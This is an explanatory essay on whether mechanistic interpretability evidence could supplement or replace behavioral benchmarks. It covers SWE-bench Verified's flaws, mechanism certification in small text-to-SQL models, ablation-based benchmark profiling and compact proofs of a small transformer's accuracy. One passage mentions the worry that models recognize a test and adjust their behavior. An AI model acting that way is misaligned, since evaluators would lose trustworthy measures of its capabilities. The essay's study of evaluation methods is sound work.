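# Could mechanistic explanations replace behavioral benchmarks as evidence of model capability?

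## What benchmarks and internal explanations each show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that grades an AI model by its outputs. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, researchers and governments treat the scores as a measure of what it can do. Evidence can also come from a mechanistic explanation, which is a causal account of how the parts inside a neural network produce a behavior. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability develop these explanations by examining and altering the network's internal calculations.

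Benchmarks are cheap to run and make it easy to compare models, but a score doesn't show how a model got its answers, so it's unclear whether the model will do as well on new questions. Internal explanations can provide evidence about both, but they take much more work and require access to the network itself. Some researchers therefore want internal evidence to partly replace benchmarks, and a few want it to replace them entirely.

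### Capability and score

If a small language model answers 57 when someone types "What is 23 + 34?", most people would call that some evidence that the model can add. How strong that evidence is depends on what "can add" means.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Trying in this sense does not require intentions. A model counts as trying to add when adding is the best explanation of its output, which excludes answers that are correct by luck. For example, if the prompt tells the model to answer 57 to every question, and the question happens to be 23 + 34, the correct answer is not evidence that the model can add.

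Harding and Sharadin suggest a test for telling the cases apart. If a model is adding, its output should change when one of the numbers changes, and stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". Both parts of the test are necessary, because a model that always prints 57 would pass the rewording part. *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (2026) works out the conditions under which a common class of behavioral test likewise cannot distinguish a system that has some property from one that ignores its input.

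A capability also differs from any particular display of it, a distinction psychologists and linguists call competence versus performance. An expert on Chinese vases who misjudges one in bad light is still an expert. A language model's performance similarly depends on its set-up, meaning the wording of the prompt, the tools available and the software that feeds the model its task. Harding and Sharadin treat all of these as background conditions and identify the model with its core mathematical function. A capability is what a model can reliably do under stated conditions when someone prompts it or sets it up to do so. A low score under one set-up is weak evidence that the capability is missing, since another set-up might bring it out.

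On this definition, how the model adds matters less than one might think. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could store every answer in a table. Harding and Sharadin accept that someone who had memorized every existing vase could fairly be said to have the ability to spot forgeries. By the same reasoning, a model that relies on the table can add two-digit numbers, though it cannot add three-digit ones. The method matters to capability because it determines what happens on untested inputs. Harding and Sharadin also allow a stricter standard, since a definition of success may include conditions on the model's internal states as well as on its output.

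### From a sample of tasks to a wider range

A benchmark estimates a model's accuracy on a set of tasks from a sample of them. Suppose an evaluator draws 500 of the 8,100 two-digit sums at random and the model gets 450 right, or 90%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the model's accuracy over all 8,100 sums is very probably between 87% and 93%. This estimate applies only to the set the evaluator sampled from, and the user may care about three-digit sums or sums that appear in an invoice.

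Most real benchmarks are in a worse position than this one, because nobody can list all "software engineering tasks" and draw from them at random. Benchmarks can also be contaminated, meaning that test questions appear in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that even a single copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate a score. Contamination is also hard to check for afterwards. *Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) cites work in which the available detection methods agreed very little with one another.

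Shortcuts are subtler because they don't require a leak. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, but researchers reached 67% accuracy on a popular dataset with a classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair. It could do this because the people who wrote the sentences had left telltale patterns in them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite later work which found that models trained on full pairs do not necessarily rely on this shortcut, even when it is available. The scores alone had not shown which models used it.

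Benchmarks also saturate. Models often reach a benchmark's ceiling well before they have the broader skill it stands for, as Barez and colleagues note, and the score then no longer separates a good model from a better one. Finally, the grading can be wrong.

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, had several of these faults at once. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in August 2024. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures.

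OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's models, had not solved consistently over 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. For example, one set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

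The 59.4% error rate applies only to problems chosen because a model kept failing them, not to the whole benchmark. Those 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed, well above the 5–10% that the research group Epoch AI once estimated. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure further improvement.

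Some models were also passing problems that they should not have been able to pass. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark, and each could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. Leaked answers and over-strict tests make each other worse, because a model that has seen the original fix knows the arbitrary name that the hidden test requires. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder leaks. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labeled "Flawed". It also reports that when Epoch AI upgraded the software around the models in February 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly, even though their competence did not change.

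Engineers read the tests, and prompts drew out the memorized text, so none of this required looking inside a model. An explanation of a network's internals could in principle show that an answer came from memory, but it could not show that a test rejects correct code.

### Tools for looking inside

Behavioral tests cannot reveal some differences between systems. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two small networks that give the same outputs for the same inputs at a chosen delay, although the units of one feed back into each other and those of the other form a one-way chain. No number of behavioral trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four. But if one unit is left unrecorded, quite different mechanisms can produce identical data.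 Because the two networks behave alike at that delay, they have the same capability there, so the internal evidence shows a difference in mechanism and not in capability.

The tools are easiest to follow on the model that does addition. A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which recalculates the numbers from the layer before. The weights are numbers set by training that determine what each layer does, and they are the same for every question. The activations are the numbers a layer computes for one particular input, so "23 + 34" and "63 + 34" produce different ones. The last layer gives a score to every possible next piece of text, and for "23 + 34" the highest score should go to 57. Anyone who has the weights can read and overwrite all of these numbers, but someone who can only send questions to a company's server usually can't.

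Ablation means switching off or overwriting a component to see what the model can no longer do. If the model still gets 23 + 34 right without some component but fails on 27 + 35, which requires carrying a one, the component probably matters for carrying. But a model may still succeed after an ablation because a backup component does the same work, or fail because the overwritten values disrupted a later component.

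Activation patching is more delicate. The researcher runs the model on "23 + 34" and saves an activation, then runs it on "63 + 34" and pastes the saved activation into the same place. If the answer flips from 97 to 57, that activation carried the difference between the two questions. The effect has a simple measure. Let *d* be the model's score for 57 minus its score for 97. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

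(*d* after patching − *d* on the second question) / (*d* on the first question − *d* on the second question).

If *d* is +4 on the first question, −4 on the second and +2 after the patch, the patch has restored 6 of the 8 points between the two questions, a share of 75%. Habibi and colleagues use this kind of measure but warn that a pasted activation can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. The answer may then recover by a route the model does not normally use.

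A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off a model's activations, such as whether a sum involves a carry, without altering the model. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. For example, any activation that identifies the first number in a sum also determines whether that number is prime. A flexible enough probe could learn to predict primality, even though it plays no part in addition, because the probe is trained on the researcher's labels and its training doesn't depend on what the model's later layers do. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) adds, citing earlier studies, that high probe scores often come from superficial cues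 in the text.

A researcher can address this by changing the activation along the direction that the probe found. If the model then starts dropping its carries, the probe has led to something causal. Barez and colleagues count probing as mechanistic only once someone uses its result to alter the model. Much careful work does not take that step. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) reports that probes can reveal information that a model's behavior does not express, but leaves to later experiments whether manipulating that internal state predictably changes the computation.

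A larger claim is that a particular subset of components, called a circuit, carries out a task. In the adding model, one group of components might handle the ones digits, another might detect the carry, and a third might put the answer together. Sharkey and colleagues describe three steps for finding a circuit: breaking the network into parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guess. The test matters because the natural guess can be wrong. When researchers analyzed a small network that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face, they found that it used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent functions as combinations of waves. A person working with pencil and paper would do something very different.

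The first step is also difficult because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. One attempt to get around this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation of *N* numbers as a longer list of *M* numbers, almost all of them zero. It can approximately rebuild the original activation from this list. Each entry in the list is a "feature", which may have a readable meaning, such as "this sum carries". That label is still a hypothesis until an intervention supports it, and Lee and colleagues stress that the features depend on the data used to train the autoencoder.

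### Replace, certify or add

People who want internal evidence in evaluation are making at least three proposals, which often sound like one but carry quite different burdens of proof.

The most modest claim is that internal evidence could add to benchmarks. Lee and colleagues say that benchmarks are informative and that interpretability can "deepen and extend them", provided that its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) is a working example. It uses activation patterns to indicate how much a task draws on stored facts and how much on reasoning, then compares models using both these signals and their performance. *Position* (2026), which defends behavioral tests, similarly proposes using them to find patterns worth explaining and using mechanistic work to investigate how the model implements those patterns. This modest claim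 requires only that internal evidence give evaluators useful new information.

A stronger claim is that internal evidence could supplement a benchmark score by certifying that the model earned it by the right method. Habibi and colleagues want future benchmarks to require "mechanism certification alongside accuracy reporting". They limit this to tasks with a well-defined intended algorithm, such as looking up the right column in a database, and exclude open-ended writing, where many methods are equally good. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) tests the benchmarks themselves by ablating particular abilities inside a model and rerunning the benchmarks to see whether each measures the ability its makers claim. Certification is difficult because someone must know beforehand what the right method looks like. An examiner who expected pencil-and-paper carrying would have failed the network that added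 with Fourier transforms, although its method worked.

Some arguments for internal evidence do not apply to capability. The 2023 essay *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* accepts behavioral tests as a way to find out what a model can do. It questions their use for assessing alignment, meaning whether a model has the aims its developers intended, so its case for examining a model's internals does not apply to capabilities such as arithmetic or programming.

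The boldest claim is that internal evidence could replace running tests, and its clearest advocate is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the goal of deducing a network's average output from its structure, whereas a benchmark infers the average from examples. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports doing so for one simple class of untrained networks "without running the model even once". The approach would be most useful for rare events because, as ARC points out, an evaluator could estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without waiting for one to appear in a sample. To succeed, such an estimate must be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation, on networks that people actually use. Even then, it would estimate an average score over a range of inputs, and a person would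 still have to write the scoring rule and choose the range.

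## Two attempts to test the method behind a benchmark score

Habibi and colleagues want benchmark scores to come with a certificate that the model used the right method. In March 2026 they tested the idea on two small models they had trained themselves. They knew that only one of the models had had the chance to learn the right method, so the results of the internal test can be checked against that fact.

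### Two models that write database queries

The models translate English requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A database's schema lists its tables and their columns by name. In one example, the user asks to "pull up url from safekeeping copy". The schema has a table called `backup` with a column called `website`, so the correct query is `SELECT website FROM backup`. The intended method is to find the names in the schema that match the request in meaning and put them in the query.

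Both models began as copies of TinyStories-33M, a network with 33 million weights trained only on short stories. Habibi and colleagues then trained both on the same requests and queries, but gave the schema to only one model. They measured field accuracy, which is the share of table and column names a model gets right, and exact match, which is the share of its queries identical to the reference answer.

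| Schema in training | Schema in test prompt | Exact match | Field accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The model trained without schemas still got 93.5% of the names right, although the synonyms were supposed to make the task impossible without a schema. The way the dataset was built probably explains this. *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) uses a closed list of 200 table names and 300 column names, and replaces only half of the column names in the requests with synonyms. With 76,500 training examples of about four columns each, an average column name comes up roughly a thousand times, so a model has plenty of chances to learn that "url" usually means `website`. This shortcut would fail on a database that called the same column `homepage`, but it mostly works on this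 benchmark.

### Three rules for a pass

The internal test uses 100 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair are identical except for one word of the schema, which is the correct column name in the "clean" prompt and some other word in the "corrupted" one. Suppose the request is for the price of a product. The clean schema lists a column called `price` and the corrupted schema lists `brand` instead. Let *d* be the model's score for "price" as the next word minus its score for "brand". The schema-sensitivity gap is

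Δ = *d* on the clean prompt − *d* on the corrupted prompt.

To take invented numbers, if *d* is +3 on the clean prompt and +1 on the corrupted one, the gap is 2. The model then has to satisfy three rules:

- R1 (sensitivity): the gap must be larger than 0.4. Here it is 2, so the model passes.
- R2 (recovery): the researchers copy the activation at the changed word from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer at a time. At the best layer, this patch must restore at least 90% of the gap. If patching layer 1 raises *d* from +1 to +2.9, it restores 1.9 of the 2 points, or 95%, and the model passes.
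- R3 (reuse): the researchers find the layer where recovery succeeds most often across all the examples. This example must be recoverable there too. If that layer is layer 1, the model passes.

An example only counts as a pass if it satisfies all three rules.

The model in this example passes even though it still prefers "price" on the corrupted prompt, where no such column exists. R1 requires only a small shift in preference. The scores are logarithmic, so a shift of 0.4 multiplies the relative odds of the two words by e^0.4, or about 1.5. The formal definition of R1 also uses the absolute size of the gap, so a shift in the wrong direction can also count.

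### The model without the method passes 59% of the time

The model trained with schemas passed on 76 of the 100 pairs, and the model trained without them passed on 59. This gap of 17 points compares with about 5 points in field accuracy, so Habibi and colleagues conclude that accuracy dramatically understates how much the two models differ.

This conclusion depends on the choice of accuracy measure. The gap in exact match is 21.9 points, larger than the 17-point gap in pass rates. Exact match is stricter because a typical query contains about five names, and one wrong name makes the whole query count as wrong. If a model gets each name right 93.5% of the time and errors are independent, it will get all five right about 71% of the time, close to the measured 72.1%. The exact-match gap is also more precise, uncertain by only about one point either way, because the test set has 10,000 examples.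 The pass-rate gap comes from only 100 pairs and could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 30 points.

The 59% is a more serious problem. This model never saw a schema in training, so it can't have learned to look names up in one, yet it still passes the test more often than not. An evaluator with no twin to compare it to would have no basis for calling 59% a fail. The paper doesn't set a pass rate for certification.

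The results by type of word pair, with 20 pairs of each type, suggest where the test has trouble:

| Type of word pair | Example | Pass rate, trained with schema | Pass rate, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, both column names in training | price / cost | 55% | 25% |
| Synonyms, neither a column name | mouse / rat | 80% | 45% |
| Unrelated, both column names | price / brand | 75% | 70% |
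| Unrelated, neither a column name | mouse / car | 95% | 85% |
| Unrelated, only one a column name | price / rat | 75% | 70% |

The two models passed 49 and 45 times on the 60 pairs of unrelated words, so 13 of the 17 extra passes come from the 40 pairs of synonyms. In the top row, which is closest to the task the models trained on, the model that has the method passes only 55% of the time, even though it writes 94% of its queries perfectly.

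One plausible reason a model with no training on schemas passes is that language models tend to repeat words already in their prompt. The correct name appears in the clean schema and the wrong one in the corrupted schema, so repetition alone would produce a positive gap, even if the model didn't match the request to the schema.

R2 may also be too easy. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying a clean activation into a corrupted run shows only that the activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. In this study the two prompts differ in a single word. Before the first layer runs, the activation at that word contains the whole difference between the prompts, so patching it would turn the corrupted run into the clean run and restore 100% of the gap in any model. In later layers, some of that information has moved to other positions,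 but a model has to meet R2 only at its best layer. No model could fail R2 if the first patch comes before the first layer's calculations, and Habibi and colleagues don't specify whether it does.

They also argue that the schema-trained model has a localized, reusable circuit, because layers 0 to 2 account for 89% of its passes, whereas the other model's most common layer accounts for 34%. But this compares three layers with one. The three layers average about 30% each, so these figures do not show that the first model's passes are more concentrated. Three layers may also be most of the network, since Harrasse and colleagues describe their version of the same 33-million-weight model as having just two layers. They also found that activation patching results varied considerably, even among prompts of the same kind.

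The size of the gap might be a better measure than the pass rate. The paper's text reports an average gap of 1.88 for the schema-trained model and 0.65 for the other, a difference of 1.23 with an error range well above zero. But the paper's results table puts the overall difference at 0.93. For pairs like price / rat, the text gives a difference of 2.35 and the table gives 0.77. The two sets of numbers can't both be right for the same experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

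The test does measure something, since the schema-trained model did better on every type of pair and kept a lead of between 10 and 20 points when the researchers tried other thresholds. Habibi and colleagues recommend certification, especially in high-stakes domains, though they acknowledge that the rules become hard to write for complex tasks and that the thresholds need calibrating on control tasks where the true mechanism is known. Their two models are already such a control task, and the calibration results are discouraging.

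### Changing the input instead

A simpler test, which doesn't require looking inside either model, distinguishes the two much more clearly. When the prompt includes the schema, as it does in the internal test, one model scores 94.0% on exact match and the other 10.4%, a gap of 83.6 points.

This comparison is also weak because the model trained without schemas had never seen text in that part of the prompt, so the unfamiliar format may have hurt its performance. A fairer test would keep the format fixed, rename `website` to `homepage` in the schema, and check whether the model's query changes accordingly. R1 is already close to this, because the gap comes entirely from the model's output scores on two different inputs. Only R2 and R3 use the model's internals. The paper gives no separate pass rates for the three rules, so we can't tell whether the internal part of the test improved on the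 behavioral part.

Harrasse and colleagues had already exposed one shortcut in the TinySQL datasets by changing the input. In the simplest version, requests use the exact names from the schema. The researchers swapped names in either the request or the schema and checked whether performance dropped. They found that their small model took table names from the schema but copied column names from the request. They created the version with synonyms to prevent this shortcut.

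Researchers now run such tests on much larger systems. *LuthorSQL* (2026) used a language model to rename every table and column in eight databases, so that remembering the old names would not help a system. The reference queries were rewritten to match, and all 177 still returned the original results. In another check, models completed each benchmark question from its first half, with or without the name of the dataset. Naming the dataset brought the completions closer to the real text on all four datasets, a sign that the models had seen the questions before.

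Test results depend on which changes the tester makes. In one comparison from *EvoSchema* (2026), a score for choosing the right tables was 89.8 on the original databases and 88.8 after the tables were renamed, but 57.9 after extra tables were added. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) found that current language-model systems are not robust when the same data is organized under a different schema. A benchmark with only one schema per database can't detect this weakness.

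The main objection to relying on behavioral tests is that they only cover the changes somebody thought of. Barez and colleagues argue that a model with a high score may have learned a shallow policy that breaks under distribution shift, meaning on inputs that differ systematically from those in the test. They also worry about models that recognize a test and adjust their behavior. These are good reasons to want internal evidence, but activation patching has limited coverage too, because a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts the researcher used, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. The changed-input test is stronger evidence for a task like this one, where it's easy to say what a correct answer to the changed question would be, and it takes far less work.

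### Finding out what a benchmark draws on

A benchmark may also fail to test the ability it is supposed to measure. In October 2025, a group of Korean researchers published *Benchmark Profiling*, an ablation method for checking this.

They began with ten abilities adapted from a theory of human intelligence, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and contextual recall (finding a detail in a passage). For each ability, they had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Ten volunteers, mostly in their twenties and with at least a bachelor's degree, then matched a sample of the questions to the ten abilities. The volunteers chose the intended ability 92.2% of the time, though only 74% of the time for the worst-scoring ability.

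The next step was to find the weights that matter for each ability. The researchers scored every weight θ by

importance = |(∂*L*/∂θ) × θ|,

where *L* is the model's error on that ability's questions. The derivative measures how fast the error changes as the weight changes, so multiplying it by the weight approximates what would happen if the weight were zero. They then set the top 1.024% to zero. They restricted this to the network's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, and left alone the attention layers, which move information between positions.

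Finally they ran each benchmark on the original model and on the ten damaged copies, and computed an Ability Impact Score:

impact = (original accuracy − damaged accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy).

For example, suppose a model scores 75% on a four-choice test and 65% after losing its "deductive reasoning" weights. Guessing would score 25%, so the impact is the 10-point drop divided by the model's original 50-point lead over guessing, or 0.20. A negative impact means the model did better without those weights.

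The researchers did this for ten benchmarks and three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They report four main findings, based mostly on Llama:

- Benchmarks draw on several abilities. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, removing quantitative reasoning had an impact of only 0.060. Five other abilities mattered more, led by long-term knowledge at 0.091.
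- Benchmarks with similar labels draw on different abilities. CommonsenseQA depends most on inductive reasoning, while NQ-Open, another question-answering set, depends most on spatial and temporal reasoning.
- Programming benchmarks are sensitive to almost everything. Impacts on HumanEval reach 0.33.
- Some abilities get in the way. On LogiQA, a logic test, removing long-term knowledge gave a score of −0.010.

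The last finding is very weak. The text describes accuracy gains of one to two percentage points on LogiQA and similar gains on WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to. But the most negative score on WinoGrande is −0.0016, which by the formula is a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The scores are also hard to reconcile with the raw accuracies. Removing contextual recall lowered accuracy on NQ-Open from 17.9% to 12.0%. Chance accuracy on this benchmark is zero, so the impact score should be 0.33, but the published score is 0.088. On GSM8K, the formula gives 0.049, but the published score is 0.072. A corrected NQ-Open score would equal the highest published score for any programming benchmark, so the third finding is in doubt until someone recalculates the other scores.

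The researchers also compared the profiles of the three models and found an average similarity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. They take this as broad agreement because it is above 0.5, but by their formula, two lists of ten evenly spread scores in random order would have a similarity of about 0.8.

### How specific the damage is

If removing the "quantitative reasoning" weights lowers a model's score on a math benchmark, the model may have lost its quantitative reasoning, or it may have lost something that every task needs. An example from *Benchmark Profiling* shows how hard it is to tell which. A woman works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes every hour, and the question is how long she walks in five days. The intact model correctly answers 200 minutes. A damaged copy writes fluent sentences but multiplies five by the number of minutes in her workday instead of the number of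 hours, and gets 12,000. It could have failed at arithmetic, common sense, or keeping track of the passage.

The obvious check is to zero the same number of weights at random and see whether the benchmark score falls as much. The researchers don't report doing this. They do show that zeroing weights in the attention layers as well does far more damage, reducing accuracy on GSM8K to around 10%. That justifies leaving attention alone, but it doesn't establish that the damage from zeroing only the other weights is specific to one ability. On MBPP, the other programming benchmark, the ten impacts all lie between 0.09 and 0.13. The researchers infer that programming needs all ten abilities, but it's also possible that almost any damage of this size makes a model write broken code.

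Earlier work gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights behind mathematical reasoning in five models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Removing the weights that were most important on math problems destroyed the models' math, but also their reading comprehension and general knowledge. The researchers then spared any weight that was also among the most important for a non-math task. Removing the remaining math weights still eliminated math performance, but the other abilities fell only about as much as they did after random removal. A weight that ranks high for one ability may therefore just be important for everything, and *Benchmark Profiling* has no step that filters out such weights.

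More specific ablations are possible, at least for broad domains. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They built matched pairs of questions, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and looked for the neurons that accounted for the difference between the answers. This cancels out whatever both questions need, like reading the prompt or recognizing its format. They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, overwrote them with their values from the other question in the pair, and tested the model on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average if the second task came from the same domain and by 2.5% if it came from another. Language neurons were the most selective, and social reasoning had the smallest effect within its own domain, at 7.9%.

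However, Han and colleagues used only four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Formal reasoning includes arithmetic, logic and computer code, and the neurons for those tasks overlap substantially. The results support the idea that one can disable formal reasoning and leave language mostly intact, but they offer much less support for separating quantitative from deductive reasoning, the kind of distinction that *Benchmark Profiling* relies on.

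Scores alone can also help test whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named for. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the idea that scores on two math benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz. If they don't, there is little reason to think the benchmarks measure mathematical ability in particular. This approach compares scores across many models and doesn't identify what any single model relies on. Ablation could in principle do that, if it were specific enough.

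Each impact score comes from running a benchmark before and after an ablation, so the internal evidence depends on the benchmark scores it helps to interpret. *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) also tries to correct the scores. The researchers deliberately contaminated some models with test material, located about 5,000 neurons associated with the resulting shortcuts, and patched them before grading. Accuracy fell by 37% on average in the contaminated models and changed by only 3% in clean ones. This separation is much sharper than the one the text-to-SQL rules achieved, but the researchers again knew the models' history. Accuracy also fell in an uncontaminated model that had trained on legitimate practice problems in the same format, so the correction can penalize a model for being used to the style of the questions.

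## Proving a small model's accuracy from its weights

Results from ablation and activation patching hold only for inputs like the ones a researcher tried, but a proof could cover every possible input. Someone who knows how a network computes its answers may be able to deduce from its weights that it is right on at least, say, 95% of all possible inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved guarantees of this kind for a tiny model in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their proofs can also be used to grade explanations, because a better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

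### How the model picks the largest number

The model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64^4 possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of the total. On average, the models get 99.92% of all sequences right.

Each model is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with only one attention layer and about 8,300 weights. The layer gives each of the four numbers an attention score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and combines information from the numbers in those proportions.

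The researchers studied one of the models closely and found that it attends more to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, which multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by e^1.24, or about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 45, nearly all the attention goes to 50, but if they are 50 and 49, about 77% goes to 50 and 23% to 49. The model then copies whatever it attends to, so attending to 50 raises the output score for the answer "50" far above the others. Copying doesn't work for numbers below about 7, but this only matters when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

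The rest of the network does very little. One part makes attention depend on a number's position in the sequence, and when the researchers switched it off, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. The last number in the sequence can also influence the answer directly, without going through the attention layer, but this effect is small. Measurements on the other 150 models fit the same description.

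### Turning the explanation into a theorem

This is still an ordinary mechanistic explanation, supported by measurements and an ablation. The researchers used it to prove statements of the form

accuracy ≥ *b*,

where accuracy is the share of all 16.8 million sequences that the model gets right. Each proof consists of a computer program and a mathematical argument. The program takes in a model's weights and outputs the number *b*. The argument shows that, for any weights at all, *b* never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Someone with a new model therefore only has to run the program again. If the explanation behind the program doesn't fit that model, the guarantee will be weak, but it won't be false.

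The argument has two gaps in rigor. Gross told Filan (2025), in the podcast episode *40*, that it exists only on paper, although someone could enter it into a proof assistant, software that checks proofs. The argument also treats the weights as exact real numbers and leaves computer rounding errors to future work.

The simplest proof is an exhaustive benchmark, which means running the model on every sequence and counting the correct answers. This brute-force method gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by more than 64. The researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. To shorten a proof, they have to cover many sequences at once, which requires knowing something about the model's mechanism.

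Their "cubic" proof does this by reducing complicated sequences to simpler ones. For the sequence 5, 20, 50, 30, the proof uses sequences with the same largest and last numbers but only one other value, such as 5, 5, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. An attention layer's output is a weighted average, and the researchers used this to show that a model that gets all the simpler sequences right must also get the mixed one right. The number of cases is now on the order of 64^3, or about 262,000, instead of 64^4.

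The proof must also account for whatever the explanation leaves out. For example, the explanation treats the order of the numbers as irrelevant, which is almost, but not exactly, true. The researchers handle this with a worst-case ablation, which they call "pessimal". They assume that the unexplained, position-dependent part takes whichever of its possible values does the most damage. If the answer is still right, it is right for every order. A normal ablation, which sets that part to zero and reruns the model, wouldn't prove anything about the model with that part switched on.

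As an invented example, suppose copying gives "50" a lead of 20 points over every other answer, and the unexplained parts can change that lead by at most 5. The lead is then at least 15, so the proof can count the sequence as correct. If the unexplained parts could change the lead by as much as 25, the proof would have to count the sequence as wrong, even if the model gets it right.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

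The researchers devised 102 proofs: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 "sub-cubic" ones that avoid going through every combination of three numbers. The sub-cubic proofs group together all numbers that are sufficiently far below the largest, then assume the worst about the whole group. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy certified |
|---|---|---|
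| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, worst cases taken separately | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores simplified | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, direct path simplified crudely | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof leaves about 790,000 sequences uncertified, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. The proof in the bottom row certifies about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably sequences that repeat a single number four times, since there are 64 of those and copying fails for about seven numbers. At this model size, the two proofs with simplified components need about as many operations as the 70.2% proof. They need fewer only in larger models.

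The gap between 70.2% and 34.9% comes from how the proof combines worst cases. Suppose one component adds 5 points when the largest number is even and subtracts 5 when it is odd, while another does the reverse, so the two always cancel out. Taking the worst case of each component separately gives a loss of 10 points, which would require the largest number to be both odd and even. The researchers address this by moving the predictable part of one component into the other before taking worst cases, which doubles the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

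The brute-force figure of 2^47 operations looks too high. A network with 8,300 weights should need roughly 2^16 operations to process four numbers, or about 2^40 for all sequences. Brute force would then take about 33,000 times as many operations as the cubic proof's 2^25, rather than about four million times as many.

The advantage over brute force grows quickly with longer sequences. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The cubic proof certifies an average accuracy of 88.4% for these models in under two minutes.

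However, evaluators usually test a sample of inputs rather than every possible one, and the proof compares much less favorably with sampling. By the same rough count, the cubic proof for four numbers takes about as much computation as running the model on 500 sequences. If an evaluator drew 500 sequences at random, the model would usually get at most one wrong, and the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that its accuracy is above 99%, which is higher than the proof's 95.3%. Gross and colleagues themselves use sampling to estimate the true accuracy of their 20-number models, which is about 99.5%.

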